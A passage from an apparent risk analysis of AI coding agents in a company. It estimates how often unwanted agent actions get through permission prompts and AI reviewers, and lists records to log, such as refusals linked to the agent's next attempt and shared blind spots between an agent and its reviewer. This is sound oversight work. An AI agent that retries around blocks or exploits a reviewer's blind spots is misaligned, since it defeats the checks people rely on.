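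Users' reactions to incidents would probably lower the estimate. At a propensity of one in 1,000, the company would have about 45 unwanted effects every working day, and people would soon respond. If the company moved everyone to auto mode after ten working days, the yearly total would be about 1,770 instead of 11,225. The top row of the table therefore shows what would happen if nobody reacted.

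Individual developers may react less than their employer. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 62% of developers were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, but more concerned developers were not reliably more careful about approving commands. Any extra care may also wear off, as it seems to have among the code reviewers Yu and colleagues followed.

### What the company could log

The company could replace most of these assumptions with its own records:

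- For the share of requests that run without a prompt, how each request got permission. Claude Code can export this, according to Anthropic, but it uses the same label for allow-rules, bypass mode and harmless tools. The company would also need each session's permission mode and the commands themselves, which the export leaves out by default.
- For the pass-through rate, the outcome of harmless planted requests, some obvious and some routine-looking, with the number of earlier prompts in the session and the time the developer took to answer.
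- For the correlation between checks, both reviewers' verdicts on the same planted flaws, even when the first reviewer has already stopped them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, also suggests comparing how often an AI reviewer misses the coding agent's own flaws with how often it misses flaws from another source. A higher rate for the agent's own flaws would show that the two share blind spots.
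- For repeated attempts, every refusal or block, linked to what the agent tried next.
- For the share undone later, each restored file and reverted change, and how long the problem lasted.
- For standing credentials, the scope of each one and the dates on which someone issued, last used and revoked it.
- For the propensity, a random sample of all requests, including approved ones, that someone has checked for unwanted actions.

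The last of these takes the most work. To be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 100,000 is unwanted, the company would have to check about 300,000 requests, which is every request its agents make in six working days, and find no unwanted ones.
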